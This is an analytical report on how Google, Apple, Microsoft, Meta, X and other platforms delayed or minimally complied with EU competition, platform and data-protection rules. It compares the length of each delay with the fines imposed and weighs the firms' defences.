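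The new pages do not clearly meet the three-part test for hostile compliance. Competing services received the more prominent positions the act was meant to secure, and in July the Commission had described the changes Google was testing for shopping, hotels and flights as "substantial progress". If Google removed useful features unnecessarily, its likely benefit would be political, because annoyed users might turn against the law. That would be hostile, but it would work by making the pages worse for users rather than by defeating the act's purpose.

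### How long the changes took

The table below measures each delay from the order or legal deadline, or in the browser case from the start of the breach, until the firm made the change that the regulator accepted or that followed the regulator's decision. That change did not always mean full compliance. The last column divides the penalty by the length of the delay. For Microsoft's technical information, it combines the 2006 penalty with the reduced 2008 one.

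| Case | Period | Months | Penalty | Penalty per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, technical information | March 2004 to October 2007 | 43 | €1,140.5 million | €27 million |
| Microsoft, missing browser screen | May 2011 to July 2012 | 14 | €561 million | €40 million |
| Apple, Dutch dating apps | January to June 2022 | 5 | €50 million | €10 million |
| Apple, steering in the EU | March 2024 to June 2025 | 16 | €500 million | €31 million |
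| Google, search results | March 2024 to September 2026 | 30 | €460 million | €15 million |
| Google, steering on Google Play | March 2024 to August 2025 | 17 | €430 million | €25 million |

In the deterrence model, a firm gains from delay if the conduct earns more each month than the figure in the last column, even when a fine is certain. Outsiders do not know those earnings, but €15 million a month is a small amount for a search engine that dominates a market of 450 million people. Microsoft paid the most per month for the missing browser screen, the breach that looks most like a mistake. The comparison is crude because the markets differ in size and the figures ignore inflation, but it does not show that firms pay more for disputing the wording than for an oversight.

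The Digital Markets Act has shortened the process, but it is still slow. Under the act, the Commission should try to finish a non-compliance case within 12 months. The Apple steering case took 13 months, and the Google cases took 28. Appeals can add years. In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion that the Commission had first imposed in 2018 (*Google Android*, 2026). Firms normally have to comply while they appeal, unless a court suspends the order.

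Google has asked for such a suspension in a different dispute. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two specification decisions, issued on 16 July 2026, a week before the fines. One gives competing AI services equal access to features of Android phones. The other makes Google share search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots that offer search. The proceedings on search data had begun on 27 January, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, so they met the six-month limit.

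Google challenged both decisions in the General Court in late September. It also asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google argued that the order would expose people's private searches because the anonymisation was inadequate, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). The Commission says the measures contain strong safeguards. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would benefit, said that "the only thing an appeal buys Google is time". The measures are due to take effect in 2027, about three years after the underlying duties did.

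### What the firms do outside the EU

The act binds gatekeepers only in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. A firm that considered a change harmless might make it everywhere to save trouble. Picht and colleagues used this idea to study which duties firms resist most. They compared gatekeepers' compliance reports, contracts, blogs and help pages, and checked some of the claims by visiting the services.

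Apple, Google and Booking mostly limited their changes to the territory the act covers, while Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance extended many of theirs to Switzerland, which it does not cover. Microsoft let users everywhere uninstall its Camera and Photos apps, but only users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland could remove its Edge browser and Bing search. Google and Apple extended some data-access measures worldwide but kept their app store changes in Europe. Google said it had largely provided that data access before the act existed.

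Firms were least likely to extend a duty to other countries if the Commission was investigating it. Meta was an exception, as it also gave users in Switzerland the choice between paying and accepting tracking. The researchers conclude that firms probably limit both the substance and the territory of changes that threaten their most profitable services.

Keeping a change inside the EU is legal, so it is not hostile compliance. It indicates which duties a firm finds burdensome, but not why. A company that believed outside payments exposed customers to fraud would also allow them only where the law required it. The Commission is also more likely to investigate compliance with duties that affect large revenues, which could produce the same pattern even if the investigations had no influence on the firms.

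The study also found contradictory public information. WhatsApp told users in its "European Region", which includes Switzerland, that they would be able to message people on other services, but its contract with those services allowed them to serve only users in the European Economic Area. LinkedIn's report said in one place that a complaints procedure applied in Switzerland and in another that it did not. The study cannot prove that such confusion is deliberate, but it argues that innocent explanations become less plausible the longer companies with large legal departments leave the errors uncorrected.

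### Testing the firms' defence

Apple warns in its compliance reports that opening the iPhone to other stores and payment systems exposes users to malware, fraud and objectionable content. The act allows necessary and proportionate measures to protect a device. Some competitors have similar concerns. The messaging services Threema and Signal declined to connect with WhatsApp under the act because they feared for their users' privacy and security, although they stood to gain from access to WhatsApp's users.

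Security can justify checking an app for malware, but a commission on later purchases does not protect anyone from malware. The July decision concerned developers' freedom to promote offers and the size of Google's fees, as PPC Land pointed out. It did not order Google to stop reviewing apps, although Walker said it would force Google to dismantle safety protections on Google Play.

Apple's handling of web apps in 2024 is another reason to check such claims. In February, Apple said it would stop supporting web apps on iPhone home screens in the EU because the act required it to allow other browser engines, which it said made those apps a security risk. After developers protested and the Commission asked questions, Apple restored them within about two weeks. It kept web apps on its own browser engine, which it could have done from the start.

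Apple has also delayed features in the EU. Its Apple Intelligence tools reached European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American release, and it held back a function that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac. Apple says it cannot yet safely offer some features to competitors' devices, as the act would require. The delays could result from the extra engineering work or from an attempt to put pressure on regulators, and the dates alone are consistent with both. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, blames the act for such delays and argues that Europeans are losing features while companies remain uncertain about what counts as compliance.

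Regulators and courts have been more receptive to the claim that firms should be paid for their intellectual property. The Commission accepts that Apple and Google may charge for bringing a developer a new customer, and the American appeals court also thought some payment might be justified. The dispute in each case was over the amount. Microsoft cut its price from 2.98% of revenue to a one-time fee of €10,000. That is a reason for caution about a firm's first valuation of its own technology, though Microsoft made the cut under threat of penalties.

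Companies also complain that regulators changed their demands. When the Commission fined Apple in April 2025, Apple accused it of continuing to "move the goal posts" despite countless meetings. Meta makes a similar complaint about having users choose between paying and being tracked, an approach it says it based on a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court.

The dates mostly contradict Apple on steering. The act included the words "free of charge" when the EU adopted it in September 2022, 16 months before Apple published its first terms. Its preamble already mentioned payment for the initial acquisition of a customer. The Commission relied on that distinction between free steering and paid acquisition in its preliminary findings against Apple in June 2024, and applied it again to Google in July 2026. Apple and Google have a stronger case on the amount, since neither the act nor the Commission's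 announcements specify an acceptable rate, so a firm could understand the principle and still not know whether 5% was too much.

A firm in that position could have asked for a specification decision, but none had when Feasey and colleagues did their research. The researchers suggest some innocent reasons, such as a fear that a formal request would look like a breakdown in the talks. Firms may also have expected more favourable treatment in private, or wanted to avoid a published standard that the Commission would then have to enforce. When the Commission did issue detailed instructions on its own initiative, to Apple in March 2025 and to Google in July 2026, both companies challenged them in court. A firm can want clear rules and still object to the ones it gets. But Apple's complaint that the Commission keeps changing its requirements is hard to reconcile with its other main objection, that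 the Commission is dictating how it runs its store, because any guidance precise enough to resolve the first complaint would add to the second.

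## Decisions on reporting and transparency duties of social media platforms

Developers could calculate from Apple's fees that linking to outside payment options was unprofitable. Compliance with disclosure duties is harder for outsiders to judge, because the firm under suspicion also produces the evidence. It counts the complaints, writes the risk assessment and decides which researchers get data, so it can file every report on time and still reveal little. Many AI laws also rely on firms' own reports, so these cases are their closest precedents.

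### Facebook's complaint form in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018. Large social networks had to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and usually had a week for harder cases. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish figures on those complaints every six months. Fines could reach €50 million.

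YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to their ordinary menus for flagging a post. Facebook kept its flagging menu for breaches of its own rules and took NetzDG complaints through a "dedicated NetzDG reporting form" (Facebook, 2018). This design could reduce Facebook's legal exposure as well as its complaint count, because Facebook interpreted the law as covering only complaints made through the form.

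The three companies published their first reports in July 2018. Dawn gives these totals for items reported between January and June:

| Platform | Items reported under NetzDG | Share deleted or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |
| YouTube | about 215,000 | 27% |
| Twitter | about 265,000 | 11% |

Facebook's complaint total looked wrong only when compared with the other two firms' reports. Twitter had far fewer German users but more than 150 times as many complaints. Facebook's deletion rate fell between those of the other two, and a reader without their figures might have concluded that Germans rarely complained about Facebook. The comparison was useful only because the three firms had counted roughly the same thing over the same period. If all three had used a separate form, all three totals would have been low and none would have stood out.

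In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Facebook had left out complaints made through its ordinary menu. The office considered the special form for complaints about illegal posts "too hidden" and assumed that many users had complained through the ordinary menu instead. The fine equalled about 20 minutes of Facebook's worldwide revenue. By then Facebook had published a second report, with only 1,048 complaints for the second half of 2018.

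According to Business Recorder, Facebook responded that its reports followed the law, which it said "lacks clarity". Facebook was partly right, because the statute required an easily recognisable way to complain but did not say whether a flag under a company's own rules counted as a complaint under the law. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019), a study of the first reports from all three companies, found little useful information in them and attributed this partly to weaknesses in the law. But uncertainty about what to count does not explain why Facebook made its form harder to find than its competitors made theirs.

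The fine was not yet final in August 2019 because Facebook had announced an objection (CMS Law-Now, *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act*, 2019). Although the regulator could punish a bad report, it had no power to order a better one. The government acknowledged this gap in a bill before the Bundestag, which proposed more informative and comparable reports. Parliament amended the law in 2021, three years after the first reports, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since replaced most of it.

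### The decision against X

The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in late August 2023. The European Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined it €120 million two years later, in the first non-compliance decision under the act. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes three breaches.

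One finding concerned the blue checkmark. Twitter had given it to prominent accounts whose identity it had checked, but X gave it to anyone who paid. The Commission said that the DSA does not require platforms to verify users but does forbid them to claim falsely that they have. This was closer to ordinary deception than to hostile compliance, because X was not using the checkmark to satisfy a duty.

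The other two breaches fit the pattern of hostile compliance better. X had an archive of advertisements, as the act requires, but searches took so long that the Commission thought the delays defeated the archive's purpose. X had provided the required tool in a form that few people could use. The archive also left out what an advertisement was about and which legal entity had paid for it, which broke the wording of the act because it lists both as required information.

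X also had a procedure for researchers who wanted public data, but its terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping (collecting posts automatically), and the Commission found that its application process put up unnecessary barriers. A firm that keeps researchers out saves the cost of serving them. It also reduces p in the deterrence model for every other duty it has, because researchers document scams, illegal posts and faulty moderation, and without their work a regulator is less likely to learn of other breaches.

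X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X and accused the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction.

The full text of the European Commission's decision on X, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), became public in January 2026 through a committee of the US House of Representatives. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* notes that the Commission had not published the text and presumes that the evidence it collects in such cases should stay confidential. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the Commission treats similar platforms alike.

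In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for repairing the archive and researcher access. X promised better search, faster responses, free data for eligible researchers and an end to its contractual ban on scraping by those researchers. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the proposed changes partly adequate but judged the plan as a whole insufficient because its audit measures were insufficient. The Commission responded by clarifying several points and promising close monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

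X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit. If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited about 41 months since the duty began. The whole fine, spread over that period, comes to less than €3 million a month, about a tenth of what Apple paid per month for its European steering rules.

### Reporting tools and researcher access at Meta and TikTok

The DSA requires platforms to give users an easy way to report illegal content. The Commission counted between 11 and 20 clicks to file a report on Facebook and Instagram. In preliminary findings in October 2025, it objected to unnecessary steps in the reporting process and to an appeals system that did not let users explain themselves or attach evidence. Meta denied any breach.

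A few extra clicks can greatly reduce the number of users who finish reporting illegal content. If 5% of users gave up at each click, a two-click process would keep 90% of them, an 11-click process 57% and a 20-click process 36%. The 5% rate is hypothetical, but Meta could measure the real one, as Amazon measured how many people gave up cancelling Prime. A platform that lost two-thirds of its reports this way would publish a lower count of illegal content without falsifying any figures.

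On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content legally binding. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks and choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of supplying a legal explanation. Meta will fill in details it already has and remove prompts urging people to consult a lawyer first, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Meta must also clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports under its own rules, the two channels at issue in the German case eight years earlier. It has four months to make the changes and pays no fine.

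The settlement improves the forms but sets no standard for how Meta handles what users submit through them. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), quoted Martha Dimitratou, whose group Repro Uncensored had documented more than 700 complaints of online censorship across Europe that year. Dimitratou wants to know who will read the new attachments, how far Meta will automate the review, and how quickly it must lift wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content.

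Researchers' access to platform data remains unresolved. In October 2025, the Commission also found that the procedures for requesting data from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, noted that the findings against Meta were still open 13 months later. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no decision on access to TikTok data either.

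TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive. It promised to show each advertisement as users saw it, including the links, and to update the archive faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted the commitments on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X partly over its own archive. TikTok settled seven months after its preliminary findings, while X had not settled 17 months after its own. TikTok's settlement shows that a large platform could agree to build a fuller archive. It does not prove that X acted in bad faith, since a firm may sincerely prefer to argue its case in court.

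### Risk assessments

The largest platforms must also assess each year how their services might spread illegal products, harm children or distort elections, and must reduce the risks they find. A firm can technically meet the duty to write an assessment with one so general that it would apply equally to any of its competitors.

In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over its 2024 risk assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises the assessment for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from Temu's own service. The Commission had independent evidence of the risk from a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers found that buyers were very likely to come across unsafe or otherwise illegal goods, including baby toys and small electronics.

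Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu disagreed with the decision and called for clear, consistent rules. The act does not prescribe a template, so a firm could be unsure how much detail to include, but it would be harder for it to think that an assessment of its own service needed no evidence from that service.

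The main decisions on disclosure and risk assessment since mid-2025 are below. The last column counts from the opening of proceedings.

| Date | Platform | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Binding commitments, including on advertising transparency and researcher access | 15 |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine; action plan accepted in July 2026 | 24 |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments on its advertising archive | 22 |
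| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine; action plan accepted in October 2026 | 19 |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | 28 |
| November 2026 | Meta | Binding commitments on reporting tools and appeals | 31 |

The AliExpress fine followed preliminary findings that the company had underestimated the risk of illegal products. Other cases have not reached a final decision. In July 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The December findings on scam advertisements also concern Meta's risk assessments. TikTok received preliminary findings in February, July and November, the last about the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed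 over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the heavier duties normally begin four months after designation.

### Tests of the published material

Platforms must send the Commission a short statement of reasons each time they remove or restrict content. The Commission publishes these statements in a database, which opened in September 2023. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analyses all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days and compares them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies.

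Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), studied 156 million statements from two months. Per user, TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions as X. That gap resembles the one in Germany but is weaker evidence of underreporting, because X had openly loosened its moderation and may have removed much less. X also reported making every decision without automation, although its own transparency report described automated detection. This seems more likely to be carelessness than strategy, since X gained little from a claim that its other report contradicted.

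The database is partly at fault. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Almost all the statements cited a breach of the platform's own terms rather than the law. A platform can truthfully cite its terms for a post that is also illegal, and readers then can't tell that the post was illegal. The database also omits any decisions that platforms did not submit.

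Researchers need a second source to find omissions in the data a platform provides. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tested the interface through which approved researchers request data from TikTok. They looked up videos from the records of users who had donated their data, and the interface returned no information for one in eight. The missing videos included advertisements and some from TikTok's own official accounts, so the gaps were not random. A researcher studying advertising would have got a distorted sample without any warning.

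Mozilla and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, examined the advertising archives of 11 large technology companies for *Full Disclosure* (2024). They found gaps in all of them and judged X's the worst. The Commission fined X more than a year and a half later.

The yearly risk assessments, which platforms first published in late 2024, contain less that can be measured. A group of European civil society organisations complained that the first round concentrated on what users post, said little about the platforms' own design and gave few figures to show that safety measures worked. These organisations are campaigners, and they did not use a scoring system that others could repeat. The act also requires a yearly independent audit, but the platform hires and pays the auditor. An auditor can confirm that a firm completed an assessment without testing whether the assessment's conclusions are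 true, a weakness Waldman found in Facebook's privacy assessments for the FTC.

### Vague templates, privacy and haste

Firms can give innocent explanations for much of this. The first large platforms to be designated, in April 2023, had only four months before their duties began. The Commission did not adopt common templates for transparency reports until November 2024, and platforms began collecting data for them in July 2025. Differences between earlier reports are therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

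Privacy is also a serious concern, especially since Facebook's loose controls over outside access to data led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. When the Commission criticised TikTok's researcher access in 2025, TikTok replied that relaxing its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile them. That argument is strongest for small accounts and deleted posts, but it does not explain why an interface would omit TikTok's own official videos or why an advertising archive would hide the company that paid for an ad.

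Faults caused by haste should fade as firms gain experience. Yet two years after the duty began, making a report with Meta's tools still took up to 20 clicks, and according to the Commission, the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Delay alone does not establish a motive, because large companies also neglect tools that bring in no money.

A regulator would need the firm's internal measurements to tell neglect from intent. For a reporting form, these would include how many people opened it, where they gave up and which other designs the firm had tested. The firm was probably careless if it never looked at those numbers, but it has more to explain if it saw that most users gave up and kept the form anyway. The best evidence of intent would be that the firm tested a simpler form and rejected it because it produced more reports. In the German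 case, the office could have asked Facebook how many posts were flagged through its ordinary menu instead of relying on an assumption about missing complaints.

The regulator also needs a measurement that the firm does not control, such as test purchases or donated data. It can then check whether errors in the firm's disclosures mostly favour the firm, as missing advertisements, uncounted complaints and understated risks do. It also needs the power to order a specific repair, which the German office lacked, because a firm that fails to carry out such an order can no longer claim that it misunderstood what was required. X will face this test of whether it carries out a specific order in January 2027, and Meta will face it at the end of March.

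## Meta's changing grounds for using personal data in advertising

Meta has a longer record of responding to regulators who reject its position in data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Only three could plausibly cover personalised advertising by a private company: the user's consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, and the company's legitimate interests. Meta has relied on each of these at some point since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and has shown Europeans personalised advertising throughout.

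### Contract, 2018 to 2023

Before the GDPR, Facebook and Instagram relied on users' consent to process their data. The new law made that riskier, because users must give consent freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. On 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect, Meta (then called Facebook) switched to contract as its legal basis for most processing. Users had to click "I accept" on new terms of service or lose access. Meta argued that accepting the terms created a contract for a personalised service that included personalised advertising, and that it needed users' data to deliver that advertising.

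The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints the same day. It argued that Meta was really still asking for consent and forcing people to give it by threatening to shut them out. Contract normally covers processing a company cannot avoid, such as an online shop passing a customer's address to the postal service, according to noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023). If a company could make any use of data "necessary" by mentioning it in its terms, it would never have to ask for consent.

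The complaints went to the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead authority. The Commission sent other national authorities a draft decision on Facebook in October 2021 and one on Instagram in April 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Irish regulator to issue revised Meta rulings after dispute with EU counterparts* (2023). In its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the Commission explains that it dismissed the claim of forced consent because Meta was not relying on consent. It also thought Meta could in principle rely on contract, since personalised advertising was central to the bargain users accepted. But it found that Meta had not told users clearly which legal basis it was using for what, and proposed fines for that.

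Ten of the 47 authorities that reviewed the drafts objected, mostly to the part about contract. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities can jointly overrule one of their members. In December 2022 the board decided that personalised advertising was not a core element of either service, so a contract could not justify it. The Irish authority had treated Facebook as a personalised service that includes advertising, but the board considered it a social network funded by advertising. The board's view is more convincing because the Irish one lets a company decide what is necessary by how it describes its own product.

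The Irish authority had to adopt the board's conclusion. In January 2023 it announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and gave Meta three months to comply. The fines in its draft decisions were at most €36 million and €23 million, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), so the total rose more than sixfold. noyb claimed a more than tenfold increase, but it compared the draft fine for Facebook alone with the final fines for both services. LexBlog reported that Meta said it would appeal and that it used a combination of legal bases.

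The board also ordered a new investigation into whether Meta was processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, a question the Irish authority had not examined. The Irish authority considered this an overreach and sued to have the instruction annulled. It lost in the General Court two years later, in January 2025. Meta stopped relying on contract in April 2023, after running personalised advertising on that basis for 58 months.

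### Legitimate interests, 2023

noyb announced in January 2023 that Meta would now have to give users a yes-or-no choice. But the Irish order only required Meta to find a valid legal basis, and on 5 April Meta switched to legitimate interests. A company can use this basis without asking anyone, provided it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override users' own interests and rights. Users can object, but the processing goes ahead unless they do.

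Whitaker, a lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve, writes that the change worried authorities across the EU and that Norway's authority urged its Irish counterpart to impose a temporary ban. Norway banned the practice within its territory in July.

That month the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case from Germany, where the competition authority had in 2019 prohibited Meta from combining data from different sources without users' consent. The court held that contract could justify personalised advertising only if the service could not work without the advertising. It also rejected legitimate interests as a justification, because users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to use their data for advertising without their consent. In October the EDPB extended Norway's ban to the rest of Europe. Meta had by then promised to ask for consent. It began doing so in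 November, four months after the judgment, having gone another seven months without asking by relying on legitimate interests.

This step looks the most like hostile compliance, because when the authorities ruled out one way of avoiding consent, Meta adopted another. Meta could fairly answer that no authority had yet ruled on legitimate interests for its advertising. But it had some warning, because TikTok had planned a similar switch in July 2022 and suspended it after the Italian authority warned that it would be illegal.

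### Pay-or-consent, 2023 to 2024

The court also said that users who refuse consent must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", which gave Meta an opening to charge them. In November 2023 Meta asked users of Facebook and Instagram to choose between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 in the phone apps. Meta could now say that anyone who kept using the free version had consented.

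The legal question is whether people consent freely when refusing costs them about €120 a year. In April 2024 the EDPB said in an opinion that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only consent or pay. It advised platforms to consider also offering a free version with less intrusive advertising. The opinion gave general guidance and did not order Meta to do anything.

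The Digital Markets Act had begun to apply to Meta a month earlier. It requires a gatekeeper to get consent, as the GDPR defines it, before combining people's data across its services, and its preamble calls for a less personalised but equivalent alternative for people who refuse. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 25 March 2024 and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission’s Stick-Without-A-Carrot DMA Enforcement*, also invoked the act's anti-circumvention clause.

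In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, part of the Commission's reasoning was that people depend on these networks for their social and often their professional lives, so they have no real bargaining power, and those who neither consent nor pay risk isolation. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that the decision covers only the period from March 2024, when the duty began, to November 2024, when Meta added a third option. That is eight of the 12 months in which personalised advertising continued under the two-way choice.

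### Less personalised ads, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Meta cut the subscription price by about 40% and introduced a free option with "less personalised ads", which it said used less data. Users first had to choose between paying and seeing ads. If they chose ads, a screen told them they were "all set" before they had reached the choice between the two kinds of advertising. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, considers it highly likely that most users stopped there (*Users still stuck in the mud*, 2026). That is plausible, but BEUC had no usage data. Meta also interrupted the less personalised version with ad breaks.

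Under threat of periodic penalty payments, Meta made small changes in June 2025 and promised larger ones for January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first time such a choice would appear on Meta's networks, which suggests that the Commission did not regard the 2024 version as an effective choice. Its published decision had left the matter open, stating that "it is possible that Meta's non-compliance is ongoing", according to Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*

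The January 2026 design dropped the "all set" screen. BEUC argues that it still breaks the law, because users reach the less personalised option only after choosing ads over a subscription, and because Meta probably preselects their previous setting. If so, someone who never saw the second question in 2024 would start with full personalisation selected. BEUC also objects to the ad breaks. The act's preamble allows a worse service only where the missing data directly causes it, and a lack of personal data does not require Meta to interrupt anyone's browsing. Meta may have a commercial reason for the breaks, to make up for lost revenue, but not a technical one.

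Some of BEUC's criticisms are weaker. It says the sentence "Your ads will be less related to your interests" steers people towards tracking, but the sentence is accurate and users would probably want to know this. BEUC has also filed complaints against Meta since 2023, so it is writing as an opponent.

In June 2026 the General Court ruled that Facebook Marketplace should not fall under the Digital Markets Act, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The ruling is unlikely to change much for advertising, because the consent duty also covers data that a gatekeeper takes from its unregulated services. Another case could matter more. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court whether a company misleads consumers by advertising a service as free when it makes money from their data, and Meta still calls its version with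 ads "free of charge".

### Where the time went

| Meta's approach | Period | Months | Authorities' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | May 2018 to April 2023 | 58 | Ruled unlawful |
| Legitimate interests | April to November 2023 | 7 | Ruled unlawful |
| Pay-or-consent with two choices | November 2023 to November 2024 | 12 | Ruled unlawful for the last 8 months |
| First less personalised option | November 2024 to January 2026 | 14 | Commission reserved its decision in April 2025 |
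| Revised choice | January to December 2026 | 11 | Commission said it would gather evidence on uptake |
| Total | | 102 | |

Rulings against Meta therefore cover 73 of the 102 months. The ruling for the eight months under the Digital Markets Act concerns combining data across services, which is narrower than personalised advertising as a whole.

Meta directly caused less of this delay than the total suggests. It relied on contract as its legal basis for 58 months, of which 40 passed before the Irish authority circulated its first draft and another 14 before the board ruled. Meta then took four months to switch to another one. It took four months to act on the 2023 judgment, seven to add a free option after the board's opinion, and nine to introduce the revised choice after the 2025 fine. These four periods total 24 months. For most of the remaining time, authorities were investigating, disagreeing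 with each other or examining Meta's latest design. How long a firm's legal argument can delay compliance therefore depends largely on the regulator.

Public dates can be used to divide up the delay in a single case like this, but not to estimate how many other firms behaved the same way. noyb targeted one of the world's largest advertising companies, filed on the first possible day and pursued the case for years. A firm that changed its legal basis after one letter from a regulator would have left almost no record. Schrems said in 2023 that he knew of no other company that had tried to ignore the GDPR "in such an arrogant way". He is Meta's best-known opponent, but if he was right, Meta was unusual and its case is a poor guide to the average firm. To estimate how common such conduct is, researchers would need to choose a sample of companies without knowing how their cases ended.

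### Penalties and advertising revenue

noyb's *Irish Data Protection Authority gives € 3.97 billion present to Meta?* estimates what Meta earned while it relied on contract. Meta reported €84.7 billion in European advertising revenue from the third quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2022. noyb reduced this to €72.5 billion to leave out users outside the EU. That could be too high or too low, because it assumes that a user in Britain or Turkey brings in as much as one in the EU.

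Those 17 quarters are 51 months. If revenue stayed at the same average throughout the 73 months that authorities have ruled unlawful, the sum is:

€72.5 billion ÷ 51 = €1.42 billion a month

€1.42 billion × 73 = about €104 billion

€390 million + €200 million = €590 million in fines

€590 million ÷ €104 billion = about 0.6%

Meta was fined both for lacking a legal basis and for giving users unclear information. The fines total €390 million, about 13 days of its EU advertising revenue.

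Revenue overstates what Meta gained, because it could have sold advertising based on the content of a page, and some users would have agreed to tracking if it had asked them properly. The fines, about €8 million for each of the 73 months, should instead be compared with the extra profit Meta made by not asking. If that profit equalled 5% of revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, Meta would have gained about €71 million a month, or €5.2 billion over the whole period, almost nine times the fines. After the 2025 decision, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also put the stakes in the billions, saying that forcing Meta to change its business model amounted to a "multi-billion-dollar tariff".

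The EDPB had told the Irish authority to take Meta's financial gain into account. The authority replied that it could not estimate the gain, although noyb points out that the authority had the power to demand the figures from Meta. noyb puts the maximum fine, 4% of a year's worldwide revenue, at €4.36 billion, which is €3.97 billion more than Meta had to pay. Even the maximum would have equalled only about three months of EU advertising revenue. noyb concludes that breaking the law "absolutely paid off", but it counts almost all of Meta's revenue as a gain from the violation. The conclusion is probably still right, because the violation would have paid off if the extra profit exceeded just 0.6% of revenue.

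### Meta's defence

Meta can say that it followed its lead authority, the Irish DPC. The two met ten times between November 2017 and May 2018, according to noyb's *Overview over Cooperation between Irish DPC and Facebook* (2021). In September 2018 Meta told the DPC that it "has not materially changed its compliance approach since these meetings". The DPC later maintained that the meetings were not binding, and it has not disclosed what was discussed. noyb also obtained drafts of European guidelines from 2018 that would have let social networks rely on contract for advertising. The EDPB had removed the authorities' names from the drafts, but noyb attributes them to the DPC, partly from the formatting. Another regulator commented that the approach "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument".

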